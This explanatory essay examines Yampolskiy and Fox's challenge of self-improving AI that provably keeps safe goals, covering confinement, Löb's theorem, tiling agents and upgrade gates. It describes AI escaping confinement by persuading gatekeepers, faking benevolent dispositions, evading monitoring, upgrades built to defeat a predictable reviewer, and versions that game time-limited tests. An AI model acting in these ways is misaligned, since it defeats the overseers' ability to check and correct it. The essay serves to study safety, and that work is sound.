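# Yampolskiy and Fox's Grand Challenge: Self-Improving AI That Can Prove It Stays Safe

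## What Yampolskiy and Fox asked for

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better version of itself, which designs the next, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than they could, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers argued that an AI that could improve itself would want to, because greater capability helps with nearly any goal. Salib (2026) restates this standard account and disputes it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*.

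In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, asked other researchers to find a way to make self-improving AI safe. Their paper, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, set what they called a "grand challenge" to build AI systems with "human-friendly values that they provably retain" while each version designs the next. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, they meant AI at a roughly human level of ability or above. The philosophy journal *Topoi* published the paper online on 24 August 2012 and printed it in volume 32 the following year, so citations give either date.

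### Machine ethics and Friendly AI

Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally, was growing quickly around 2011, but Yampolskiy and Fox thought it had made no real progress. They complained that most papers argued over which existing school of ethics (Kantian, utilitarian, Jewish and so on) to install in a machine, and that the machines under discussion had human-level intelligence at most. They wanted an engineering discipline for stronger systems, which they named AI safety engineering.

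Much of the challenge's content came from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fox was an associate there, and Yampolskiy had been a visiting fellow, according to the biography under Yampolskiy's *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?* (2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had developed the idea of "Friendly AI" at book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The institute later defined the term as AI with benevolent motivations "that are reliably stable under self-improvement". The challenge adds a requirement for proof to that definition, which already includes benevolence and stability.

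### From safety to goal preservation

Yampolskiy issued an earlier version of the challenge alone, at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011. That paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, takes up eight pages of the conference volume, Müller's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), and the *Topoi* paper expands on it. In the earlier paper, Yampolskiy asked for systems "capable of proving that they are in fact safe" under recursive self-improvement. In the *Topoi* abstract, he and Fox ask for values that systems "provably retain". Proving that a system retains its values is different from proving that it is safe.

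Write A₀ for the system that people build, and A₁, A₂ and so on for the generations that follow. The 2011 wording asks for a proof of safety:

- for every n, Aₙ is safe.

The *Topoi* wording asks for a proof of goal preservation, the property that a successor pursues the same goals as the system that built it:

- for every n, Aₙ₊₁ has the same goals as Aₙ.

If every step preserves goals, then every generation has the same goals as A₀. To conclude that they are all safe, we must also assume that A₀'s goals are good for people and that a system with good goals acts safely. The second assumption might be false, since a system with good goals could still cause harm by mistake. Safety also doesn't require goal preservation, because a chain of systems could drift from one harmless goal to another.

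Goal preservation therefore protects bad goals as well as good ones. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, a second paper from the same conference, Yampolskiy (2012) imagines a superintelligent machine ordered to make all people happy. It notices that happy people smile, so it forces surgery on people to give them permanent smiles. A flawless proof that this machine preserves its goals would guarantee that every later generation of it continued the surgery.

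In the *Topoi* abstract, Yampolskiy and Fox call for "human-friendly" values, which rules this machine out. But "provably" applies only to retaining the values, so someone has to establish by other means that they are friendly. Yampolskiy and Fox thought this would be difficult, since ethical norms vary between societies and between people, and a system that maximizes one value while neglecting the rest tends towards disaster. For AI that engineers design from scratch, they describe two tasks, defining goals that help humanity and then preserving them. Where they state the challenge in full, they return to the word "safety", so the text supports both readings, and a result about goal preservation alone would answer only part of what they asked.

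### Why the system has to want to be safe

Yampolskiy and Fox argue for building safety into an AI's goals by ruling out alternatives such as confining the system. They start from the premise that the AI will become very powerful. A machine of roughly human ability will look for good ways to achieve its aims, and one of them is to raise its own intelligence by adding hardware and continuing its engineers' work on its software. They expect such a machine to become superhuman soon. They also expect most possible minds to be quite unlike human ones. AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, can take any reward function, so high intelligence does not imply concern for people. An agent whose goals left people out would still have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and it would take them because it would be much more powerful than people.

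Yampolskiy and Fox first reject rules as a safeguard. They argue, with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as the familiar example, that no list of rules covers every situation and that rules interact to create loopholes. A system smarter than the people who wrote its rules will be better at finding those loopholes. It will also meet circumstances that its programming, training and tests did not cover. A moral exam would not help, because a machine can predict how people would answer a moral question without having any motive to act on the answer.

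The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should care mainly about whether robots obey the law and respect property, and much less about what robots want. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that this may be enough while machines are near human ability, but not once machines far exceed it. They argue that such machines could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing that people could offer in trade.

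Yampolskiy and Fox also consider a subtler scheme, drawing on the AI writer J. Storrs Hall, in which weak early AIs have an incentive to adopt dispositions that others can verify, and people keep verifying them as the AIs grow stronger. An engineered system can make this easier by showing its source code. They reply that a system would do even better by faking a benevolent disposition, if it could. If AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at verifying AIs, a reassuring appearance does more harm than good. This objection is also relevant to their own challenge, in which people check what a stronger system shows them. Formal proof is probably the best defence, because a simple program can check each step, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

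Confinement means running the system in sealed hardware with narrow channels to the outside. Yampolskiy had designed a confinement protocol based on "safe questions", whose possible answers people fix in advance and can verify without help. For example, a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, could ask the confined AI which to try first. The answer takes one bit per option, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and at worst a bad answer would delay the cure by three years. Even so, Yampolskiy and Fox call confinement a stopgap. A superhuman system might persuade its human gatekeeper to release it, and complete physical isolation is impossible because the machine's electrical currents interact with the outside world.

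The closest thing to an experiment is a set of role-plays that Yampolskiy recounts in the companion paper. Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five trials, using only a chat window. In three of them, he persuaded the person guarding him to let him out. The trials were few and informal, and they tested one man's persuasiveness, but they suggest that a human gatekeeper is a weak point. The rest of the argument by elimination is about machines that did not exist, and it depends on the gap in ability being very large.

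Unable to rely on rules, incentives or confinement, Yampolskiy and Fox turn to the system's goals. "The AI must want to cooperate", they write, using "want" loosely to mean that safe behaviour should follow from the system's end-goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. Greater intelligence would then make the system better at being safe, rather than better at getting round constraints.

### The demands, one by one

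The challenge proper occupies a few sentences, and it contains four separate demands:

- The system has safe and stable end-goals from the beginning.
- Any safety mechanism in the initial design still works after thousands of generations of continuous self-improvement, without human interference.
- Every generation can produce a verifiable proof of its own safety and of the safety of any upgrade.
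- The proof is open to external examination.

Yampolskiy and Fox present the proof as the ideal case. They begin the sentence asking for it with "Ideally", and earlier in the paper they say that safety should "preferably" be mathematically provable. Only the abstract includes proof in the challenge without qualification. So the challenge has a weaker version, in which good goals last, and a stronger one, in which each generation also proves that they will.

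The preference for proof is easier to understand given how small risks add up over thousands of generations. If every upgrade carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the system's goals, the chance of getting through 1,000 upgrades with them intact would be 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Over 5,000 upgrades it would be below 1%. A 99% chance of keeping the goals intact through 1,000 upgrades would require a risk of about one in 100,000 per upgrade. Real failures would not be independent, and a system may well get better at avoiding them. Still, it is hard to see how ordinary testing could establish that the risk is that low for a system more capable than its testers.

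A system can meet some of the demands and fail others. Suppose a shipping line builds a route planner, Ferry, that rewrites its own code every night. Ferry's goal is to move cargo using as little fuel as possible. With each rewrite, Ferry produces a proof that the new version minimises exactly the same quantity as the old one, and the port authority runs the proof through its own checker. An engineer approves every rewrite, and there have been forty so far.

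Ferry does well on external examination because the port authority can check everything itself. Its goals are stable but unsafe, since minimizing fuel takes no account of the crew. If a route through a storm saves fuel, every generation will take it, and later generations will be better at finding such routes. The nightly proof establishes only that the goals are preserved, while the challenge requires a proof of safety. Forty rewrites supervised by an engineer are also very little evidence of how Ferry would behave over thousands of unsupervised ones.

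### What the authors conceded

Yampolskiy and Fox did not claim to know how to meet the challenge, and they acknowledged that other researchers thought it insoluble. They wrote that practical intelligence seems to need many complex subsystems for particular problems, and that design errors increase at least in proportion to complexity, perhaps exponentially. A single bug would void any guarantee. Failing hardware or a short circuit can also alter a component after the design is finished, and a proof about the design would not prevent that.

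Two of the difficulties are mathematical. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system (a fixed set of axioms and inference rules) can prove about its own reliability, so an AI may be unable to prove its successor safe. The decision theories of the time also broke down on self-reference, where a decision depends on the state of the system making it. Yampolskiy and Fox conclude that nobody could yet formally prove that an AI would preserve its goals, but they offer one reason for hope, that the AI itself would work to keep them. Yampolskiy has since become much more pessimistic. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he compared lasting safety of this kind to a perpetual motion machine.

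### Restrictions in the meantime

Since nobody could meet the challenge, Yampolskiy and Fox also proposed an interim policy. They regard AGI research "without careful safety design in advance" as unethical, chiefly because it risks human extinction, but also because a humanlike AI might be capable of suffering. They want AI research to have review boards like those that oversee medical research. A team of experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to AGI. Narrow work would go ahead, while work that might lead to AGI would face measures "ranging from supervision, to funding limits, to a partial or complete ban". They would encourage research on AGI safety measures, provided its risks were not out of proportion to the benefits.

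Writing alone in May 2013, Yampolskiy called AGI research unethical without the qualification about safety design, but he treated work on safety and control as a possible exception to the restrictions.

When a post on the forum LessWrong, *Three new papers on AI risk*, announced the paper in 2012, one commenter objected that holding back some researchers would help ensure that others got to the technology first, and asked who would make sure the regulators were trustworthy. The paper's closest answer is the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, including a ban on some experiments. Yampolskiy and Fox point out that scientists have largely kept to these rules despite the temptation to gain an edge by cheating. This is some evidence that a research community can restrain itself, but weaker evidence that companies and governments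 would do so while racing for a technology as valuable as AGI. The Singularity Institute expected the competitive advantages of AI to make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce, and gave this as a reason for concentrating on Friendly AI instead.

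## Whether a system can prove its successor trustworthy

Yampolskiy and Fox's one reason for hope came from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In 2008 he argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its own goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions also pursue it. A system that started with good goals would then protect them through every upgrade.

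### Which agents protect their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they defined. All three try to maximize expected utility over time. A utility function u scores each situation between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later scores count for less. At every step, an agent can also replace u with a different function. The agents differ in how they evaluate the future:

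- A hedonistic agent scores future situations with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores them with its current u, but overlooks the effect that modifying itself would have on its later actions.
- A realistic agent scores them with its current u and correctly predicts how a modification would change its later actions.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace u with a function that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step. The agent's expected total is then 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5, while the rewritten function would give 10, the highest total possible. The hedonistic agent makes the change, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy scores higher for such an agent. The realistic agent uses the present u to measure how well its successor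 would play. A successor that scores every position as perfect has no reason to choose good moves, so the total drops below 5 and the agent leaves u alone. The ignorant agent is indifferent between changing u and keeping it, and may damage itself by accident.

If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. But if the designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it, and an agent meant to keep learning human values may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

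Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. Knowing this is the hard part for a system thinking about building something smarter than itself. The system could want to keep its goal and still be unable to tell whether a particular successor would serve that goal.

### Löb's theorem

One way to tell would be to prove it. Take a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic, and suppose that A₀ takes an action only when T proves that the action achieves its goal, G. A₀ is considering whether to build A₁, a faster system with the same goal, the same T and the same rule. It might reason like this:

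1. A₁ will take an action b only if T proves "b achieves G". (A₀ can read this in A₁'s code.)
2. So whatever A₁ does, T proves that it achieves G.
3. So whatever A₁ does will achieve G.

Step 3 also needs the principle that if T proves φ, then φ is true. The principle is harmless for a statement that T has already proved. But A₁ has not chosen its actions yet, so A₀ needs the principle for every statement of the form "b achieves G", whether or not T can prove that statement.

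In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. Write □φ for "T proves φ", which arithmetic can express by encoding proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, built to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ":

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), because of how we built L.
2. T can verify its own proof of line 1, and it can chain proofs together, so it proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
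3. T proves □L → □□L, since a proof of L is something that T can check.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □L → □φ.
5. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. With line 4, this gives □L → φ.
6. Line 5 is what L states, so T proves L.
7. Having proved L, T also proves □L.
8. Lines 5 and 7 give φ.

The proof works for any φ, so if T had the principle for every φ, it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1. Limiting the principle to statements about actions doesn't help, because T would then prove that every action achieves G, and A₀'s rule would permit any action. So a consistent A₀ cannot prove in general that a successor reasoning in T is right. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, A₀'s rule stops it from building even a slightly faster copy of itself.

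A₀ can prove that A₁ has the same goal, because the goal is written in A₁'s code, but it can't prove that A₁'s actions will serve that goal. Ferry, the route planner, can produce its nightly proofs because they cover only its goal. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when a proof must also cover safety.

### Checking the work in advance

A₀ could try to do without the general principle by checking each of A₁'s proofs as it arrives. The mathematician Nik Weaver describes a similar case in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. When the assistant reports a proof, the machine knows that the statement is provable but cannot conclude that it is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows that every line will be correct.

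Requiring A₀ to approve each of A₁'s outputs is merely tedious if A₁ only proves theorems. If A₁ acts in the world, waiting for approval before every action gives up much of the benefit of building a faster system. Approving all of A₁'s actions in advance is worse, since A₀ would have to predict them. If A₀ could predict every move of a better chess player, it would already play as well as that player. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked on the problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concluded that, in general, the older system has to trust the newer one because of general facts about how it reasons, without knowing what it will do.

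### A ladder of formal systems

Löb's theorem allows a system to prove a weaker one sound. If T is level 0, level 1 is T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true, level 2 adds the same axiom about level 1, and so on. An agent at one level can approve a successor that reasons at the level below.

Suppose that A₀ starts at level 1,000. It can approve A₁ at level 999, which can approve A₂ at level 998. After 1,000 handovers, A₁₀₀₀ is at level 0 and cannot approve anyone. To cover the thousands of generations in the challenge, the designers would have to start higher and know in advance how many generations they needed. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help either. The first handover from the lowest infinite level must go to a particular finite level, and the countdown begins from there. Mathematicians have defined much higher infinite levels, but any descending sequence through them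 also ends after finitely many steps.

Each generation on this ladder is also worse at mathematics than the one that built it. For example, in the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree that grows new ones. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove for each height of tree separately that the player always wins, but proving it for all heights at once takes a stronger system, such as the one a level up.

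### Attempts to get round the obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that approve successors much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found two constructions in which the agents' mathematical strength never falls below a fixed minimum.

The first uses an endless sequence of formal systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each with an axiom that the next one's theorems are true. The simplest version fails because T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a T₁ proof by adding one to every index. Its axiom about T₁ therefore implies that its own theorems are true, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem. To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff let Tₙ rely on Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. A computer can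 check this condition for any given n, and the condition always holds if ZF is consistent. But T₀ is too weak to prove that it always holds, so it can no longer convert its own proofs.

This version is consistent, but T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, T₀ itself would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and hence that ZF contains a contradiction. An agent using T₀ can trust its successors indefinitely, but it also believes that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false.

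Their second construction introduces a whole number κ whose value the agents never learn. If κ is above zero, an agent may treat a proved statement as true after lowering κ by one in that statement. When A₁ proves that an action is safe for κ steps, A₀ concludes that it is safe for κ − 1. Seen from outside, κ can be as large as we like, so the agents can continue for any number of steps. But it is unclear what an agent acting in the world would take κ to be.

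Weaver tries changing the logic by replacing "true" with "assertible", meaning that a perfect rational justification exists. In his system, any true statement is assertible, but an agent may not infer in general that an assertible statement is true. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible without being blocked by Löb's theorem. Weaver adds a rule that if a statement licenses an action, so does the fact that the statement is assertible. With this rule, the machine can act on its assistant's report without rereading the proof.

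Delegating the action itself is harder, because the first agent has to approve all the second agent's future judgements at once. In Weaver's solution, each agent acts when it can prove that "the goal is achieved" is assertible a certain number of times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). This number is κ₁ for the first agent, κ₂ for the second and so on, decreasing each time. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the κs have to be nonstandard numbers, which satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but are larger than any number we could count to. Weaver thought the two earlier constructions had a similar "nonstandard flavor" and that this was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem.

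### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust also causes trouble. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, discusses the example of a system that must press a button at some point, though it doesn't matter when. Each day the current generation can press the button or leave it to the next, and it will leave it only if it can prove that some later generation will press it.

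Suppose that every generation accepts its successor's proofs as true. Tomorrow's generation will either press the button or prove that a later one will. Today's generation trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case and that it can safely wait. Every later generation reasons the same way, so no generation ever presses the button.

The finite ladder avoids endless postponement because the last generation has no successor to leave the job to. Fallenstein and Soares studied a model in which simple designs either allowed such postponement or could not justify even obviously safe rewrites, and they offered only partial solutions.

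### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, but a system could rely on probabilities instead. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed a logic in which a system can reason about the probabilities it assigns to its own statements. It has access to those probabilities within any margin of error, but never exactly. That uncertainty avoids the contradictions that self-reference usually produces. However, no real computer could carry out the reasoning, and Fallenstein found in 2014 that the procrastination paradox returns in this logic.

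The AI safety researcher Abram Demski returned to the problem in a November 2024 post, *Seeking Collaborators*. He knew of nobody else from the earlier effort who was still working on it. Demski had "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because he expected probabilistic results to be strong enough and to need tricks that looked less suspicious. He also thought it better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove every action safe.

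Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, proved several results of this kind for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. One version chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. If the world rewards only an agent's behaviour, and not how the agent computes it, this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get the same result without doing so. But it works out everything in advance, so it never has to trust a later version whose choices it cannot predict.

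The more interesting version makes one choice at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule. Demski and colleagues show that it has no strict preference for modifying itself either, but their assumptions are severe. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not trigger another. The agent must also be able to judge how good its best option will be before finding it, which they compare to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you know the move.

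*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note written after September 2025, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate of its best option falls short by at most ε, any preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the note proves that the average size of this preference tends to zero if either the environment has a suitable structure or the agent keeps exploring all its ordinary options.

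An average can tend to zero even if the agent keeps making rare mistakes. An agent that made a bad modification in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 20 of them in the first million rounds, and its average would still tend to zero. If a change to the agent's goals is permanent, one bad round may be enough. These results also concern what the agent prefers according to its own beliefs. They don't yet give an outside examiner a proof that the agent's successor is safe, which is what Yampolskiy and Fox wanted.

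### Whether the obstacle matters

People trust colleagues and their own future selves without proof, but MIRI's researchers argued that ordinary judgement isn't reliable enough for thousands of upgrades in a row, because small risks add up. Today's methods for verifying software wouldn't be enough either, because they work through the details of a particular program. The people approving A₁ can't do that for the millionth generation, which A₁'s descendants will design on principles that nobody has yet discovered. They need a general argument that each generation reasons correctly about the next, and Löb's theorem obstructs arguments of that kind.

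Christiano doubted that people needed to solve the problem in advance. He argued that an AI able to design powerful successors would probably understand why its own design worked, and that its successors would be much like it. If people had already built one AI that did what they wanted, he did not expect that AI to have much trouble building another that did what the first one wanted. The main counter-argument is that abilities may develop unevenly. An AI specialized in mathematics and computer science might become good at rewriting itself before it became good at judging the risks, which Nick Bostrom called a "competence gap". Christiano accepted that abilities would be uneven but thought this gap unlikely. His argument is persuasive if the first AI has the right goals, but ensuring that it does is part of the challenge.

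Another suggestion is to keep one part of the system fixed. For instance, every generation could contain the same proof checker and be free to rewrite everything else. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* proposed something similar for systems that learn, which was to keep the learning algorithm unchanged and let what it learns become very powerful. Demski replied that if we don't understand the algorithm, we cannot rule out that it will produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement. A fixed checker has a similar weakness because it controls only what passes through it. A system that can act in the world could build a second machine without a checker, unless the rules also cover that.

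The best reply to the obstacle is that somebody else can supply the missing step. Löb's theorem stops T from proving its own soundness, but it doesn't stop people from reasoning in a stronger system, T⁺, which consists of T and the axiom that everything T proves is true. Suppose that every generation follows two rules: take an action in the world only if T proves it harmless, and build only successors that follow the same two rules. An examiner using T⁺ can then argue as follows:

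1. A₀ follows the rules, because people built it to.
2. If Aₙ follows the rules, so does Aₙ₊₁.
3. So every generation follows them, and T proves every action that any generation takes to be harmless.
4. Everything T proves is true, so all these actions are harmless.

One extra axiom covers any number of generations, because they all use T while the examiner stays one level above. Procrastination isn't a danger either, since a chain of systems that puts off acting forever does no harm. Each generation could prove in T that its successor follows the two rules, and the examiner would add the last step. This comes close to what Yampolskiy and Fox asked for, a proof that outsiders can examine.

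The argument falls short of Yampolskiy and Fox's full demand because no generation can complete the proof of its own safety. The examiner also has to assume that T is sound. T would need assumptions about the physical world as well as the axioms of arithmetic, which few mathematicians doubt, and a single false assumption could allow a "proof" in T that a harmful action is harmless. The argument also works only while every generation reasons in T. If a later one needs a stronger system, people will have to approve the change, although the challenge requires safety that lasts without human interference.

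## Whether a check on each upgrade can be both safe and useful

The examiner's argument holds only if every generation correctly checks that its successor follows the rules. A gate is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed upgrade, and a sound gate never accepts a bad one. The obvious gate is a thorough set of tests, which engineers rely on for nearly everything else they build, so requiring a proof instead needs justification.

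### Why good tests might not be enough

In January 2013, a few months after the challenge appeared online, Fox himself argued against relying on proof alone. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post written with Kaj Sotala, he warned that teams using messy methods would probably build AGI before the Singularity Institute (SI) finished its theory. He argued that even a design proven friendly would need shortcuts to run on real computers, and its programmers would make mistakes, so "the implementation will not itself be provably friendly". It would therefore need the same fallback safeguards as a messy design. Fox and Sotala preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety (an expected 16%) to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety (an expected 10%).

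Yudkowsky replied under the post that the 40% was an illusion. If every self-modification carries an independent risk of warping the goals, one of a billion modifications almost certainly will. To keep the total risk under 1%, the risk per modification could be about one in 100,000 over 1,000 modifications, but only about one in 100 billion over a billion.

Proof changes this arithmetic because every generation shares the main ways a proof can fail. If there is a 5% chance that an axiom is false or that the proof checker has a bug, that 5% covers the whole chain, whether it has ten generations or ten thousand. Yudkowsky thought exact methods might work for self-modification because a computer chip is such a predictable environment. He wanted an assurance short of certainty, which he had described in *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005) as a model that puts "essentially *all*" of its probability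 on friendly outcomes, provided that the chips behave as their designer said.

However, the shared risk may not be small. A cryptography research assistant in the same discussion recalled that a major peer-reviewed journal had published a theorem that turned out to be false. A student found the counterexample while trying to implement the theorem.

Yudkowsky accepted some fallback safeguards, such as a tripwire that halts the system if it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers. But he thought people should abandon the whole approach if a tripwire was triggered, and that fixing the fault and carrying on would be suicidal. Fox and Sotala granted that pursuing a proof could be right, even with little chance of success, if an intelligence explosion were certain to follow very soon after the first AGI, but they thought nobody knew whether it would. With a slower transition, imperfect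 safeguards might hold long enough for people to develop better ones.

### Objections from the limits of mathematics

The demand for proof is pointless if no such proof can exist. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised this objection in 2006 as a doctoral student. His paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the analysis of prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity. The theorem states that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg concluded that this limits what we can learn from mathematics about intelligent systems in general.

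He also sketched a proof that provably friendly AI is impossible, but the blog Nintil reported in 2016 that the sketch "wasn't solid". A reader of the blog pointed out that arguments of this kind make it hard to prove that an AI is powerful, but a safety proof doesn't need to prove that. It could prove only that if the AI is powerful, then it is safe.

A broader objection comes from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way. David Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, reached a similar result for agents and standards of acceptable behaviour.

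The usual reply is that engineers don't have to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that counts down from 100 will plainly stop, even though no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will. A designer can write a program and its proof together and discard any design for which no proof can be found. The physicist Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes how much Rice's theorem settles about traits such as being moral or contained.

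The reply is sound, but it puts a condition on the gate, which must be free to turn away programs that it cannot judge.

### An upgrade that defeats its gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, work out what happens if the gate lacks that freedom. In their setup, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. An upgrade is good if it scores higher than the current program. The gate is a program that always stops and outputs "accept" or "reject".

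Let the current program, P, output 0, so that its score is 0. For any gate, someone could build an upgrade Q as follows:

1. Q contains a copy of the gate and can refer to its own code. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.)
2. When Q starts, it runs the gate on the proposal to replace P with Q.
3. If the gate accepts, Q outputs 0. Q is then no better than P, so the gate has accepted a bad upgrade.
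4. If the gate rejects, Q outputs 1. Q is then better than P, so the gate has rejected a good upgrade.

So every gate that always answers will either accept some bad upgrade or reject some good one. The argument works for any score, including a measure of safety, that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem. They add an explicit example of an upgrade that behaves well only if the gate rejects it, much as an AI might exploit a reviewer whose decisions it can predict.

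Letting the gate toss coins doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose it judged every proposal correctly with probability at least two-thirds. Another program could then go through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever this was at least one half. That program would be a gate that never made a mistake, which is impossible because of Q. Hiding the gate's code would make Q harder to build on purpose, but Q would still exist, and a system could learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program of this kind.

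A gate can still be sound if it is allowed to reject some good upgrades. A gate that rejects everything is a trivial example. A more useful gate accepts an upgrade only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a fixed checker confirms, and this gate is sound if the formal system is. Given Q, it finds no valid proof and rejects it. Q then turns out to be good, so the gate has only missed one good upgrade.

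Moser and colleagues prove that such a gate will miss infinitely many good upgrades. To prove that a new program beats the old one, the gate has to prove that the old one scores 0. An old program may score 0 because it runs forever, and sometimes it does run forever but this can't be proved. This limitation is smaller than it sounds, because the gate can still accept infinitely many other good upgrades. Yampolskiy and Fox asked for upgrades that stay safe and did not require a system to adopt every good one.

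### What limited testing can guarantee

Q depends on having unlimited time. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, runs each for at most T steps, and counts any that haven't finished as failures. To respond to the gate's decision, Q would have to run the gate inside itself. But the gate takes more than T steps, because it runs candidates for up to T steps each, so Q runs out of time and scores 0. "Improvement" now means a higher score on this time-limited test. Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind can find an improvement in this sense whenever there is one on its list, without ever choosing a candidate that isn't one.

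The difference can become a problem over a long series of upgrades. Suppose the port authority gives up on proofs for Ferry, the route planner, and instead tests each version on six routes, with a limit of one minute per route. The first version plans all six correctly but takes more than a minute on each. Every later version plans one route faster but can no longer plan another.

| Version | Correct within a minute (test score) | Correct but slower | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
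|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The port authority sees steady progress and accepts every version, while Ferry loses half its ability. Moser and colleagues prove that this can happen over any number of upgrades. With 2k tasks, the test score can rise from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. This doesn't require the system to deceive anyone or have any information about the gate.

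Retesting now and then with a longer time limit would expose this particular decline. Nobody has yet worked out how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the retesting schedule. The same kind of decline could affect things a longer time limit wouldn't reveal, such as behaviour in situations the tests leave out.

### How many upgrades get through

A sound gate that accepts almost nothing would be safe but useless. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, set two conditions for a gate that faces an endless series of proposed changes. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe:

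- Bounded risk: δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- Unbounded use: TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

A check that rejects every upgrade fails the usefulness condition. One that allows a constant 0.1% risk per upgrade fails the safety condition, so a safe check has to become stricter over time.

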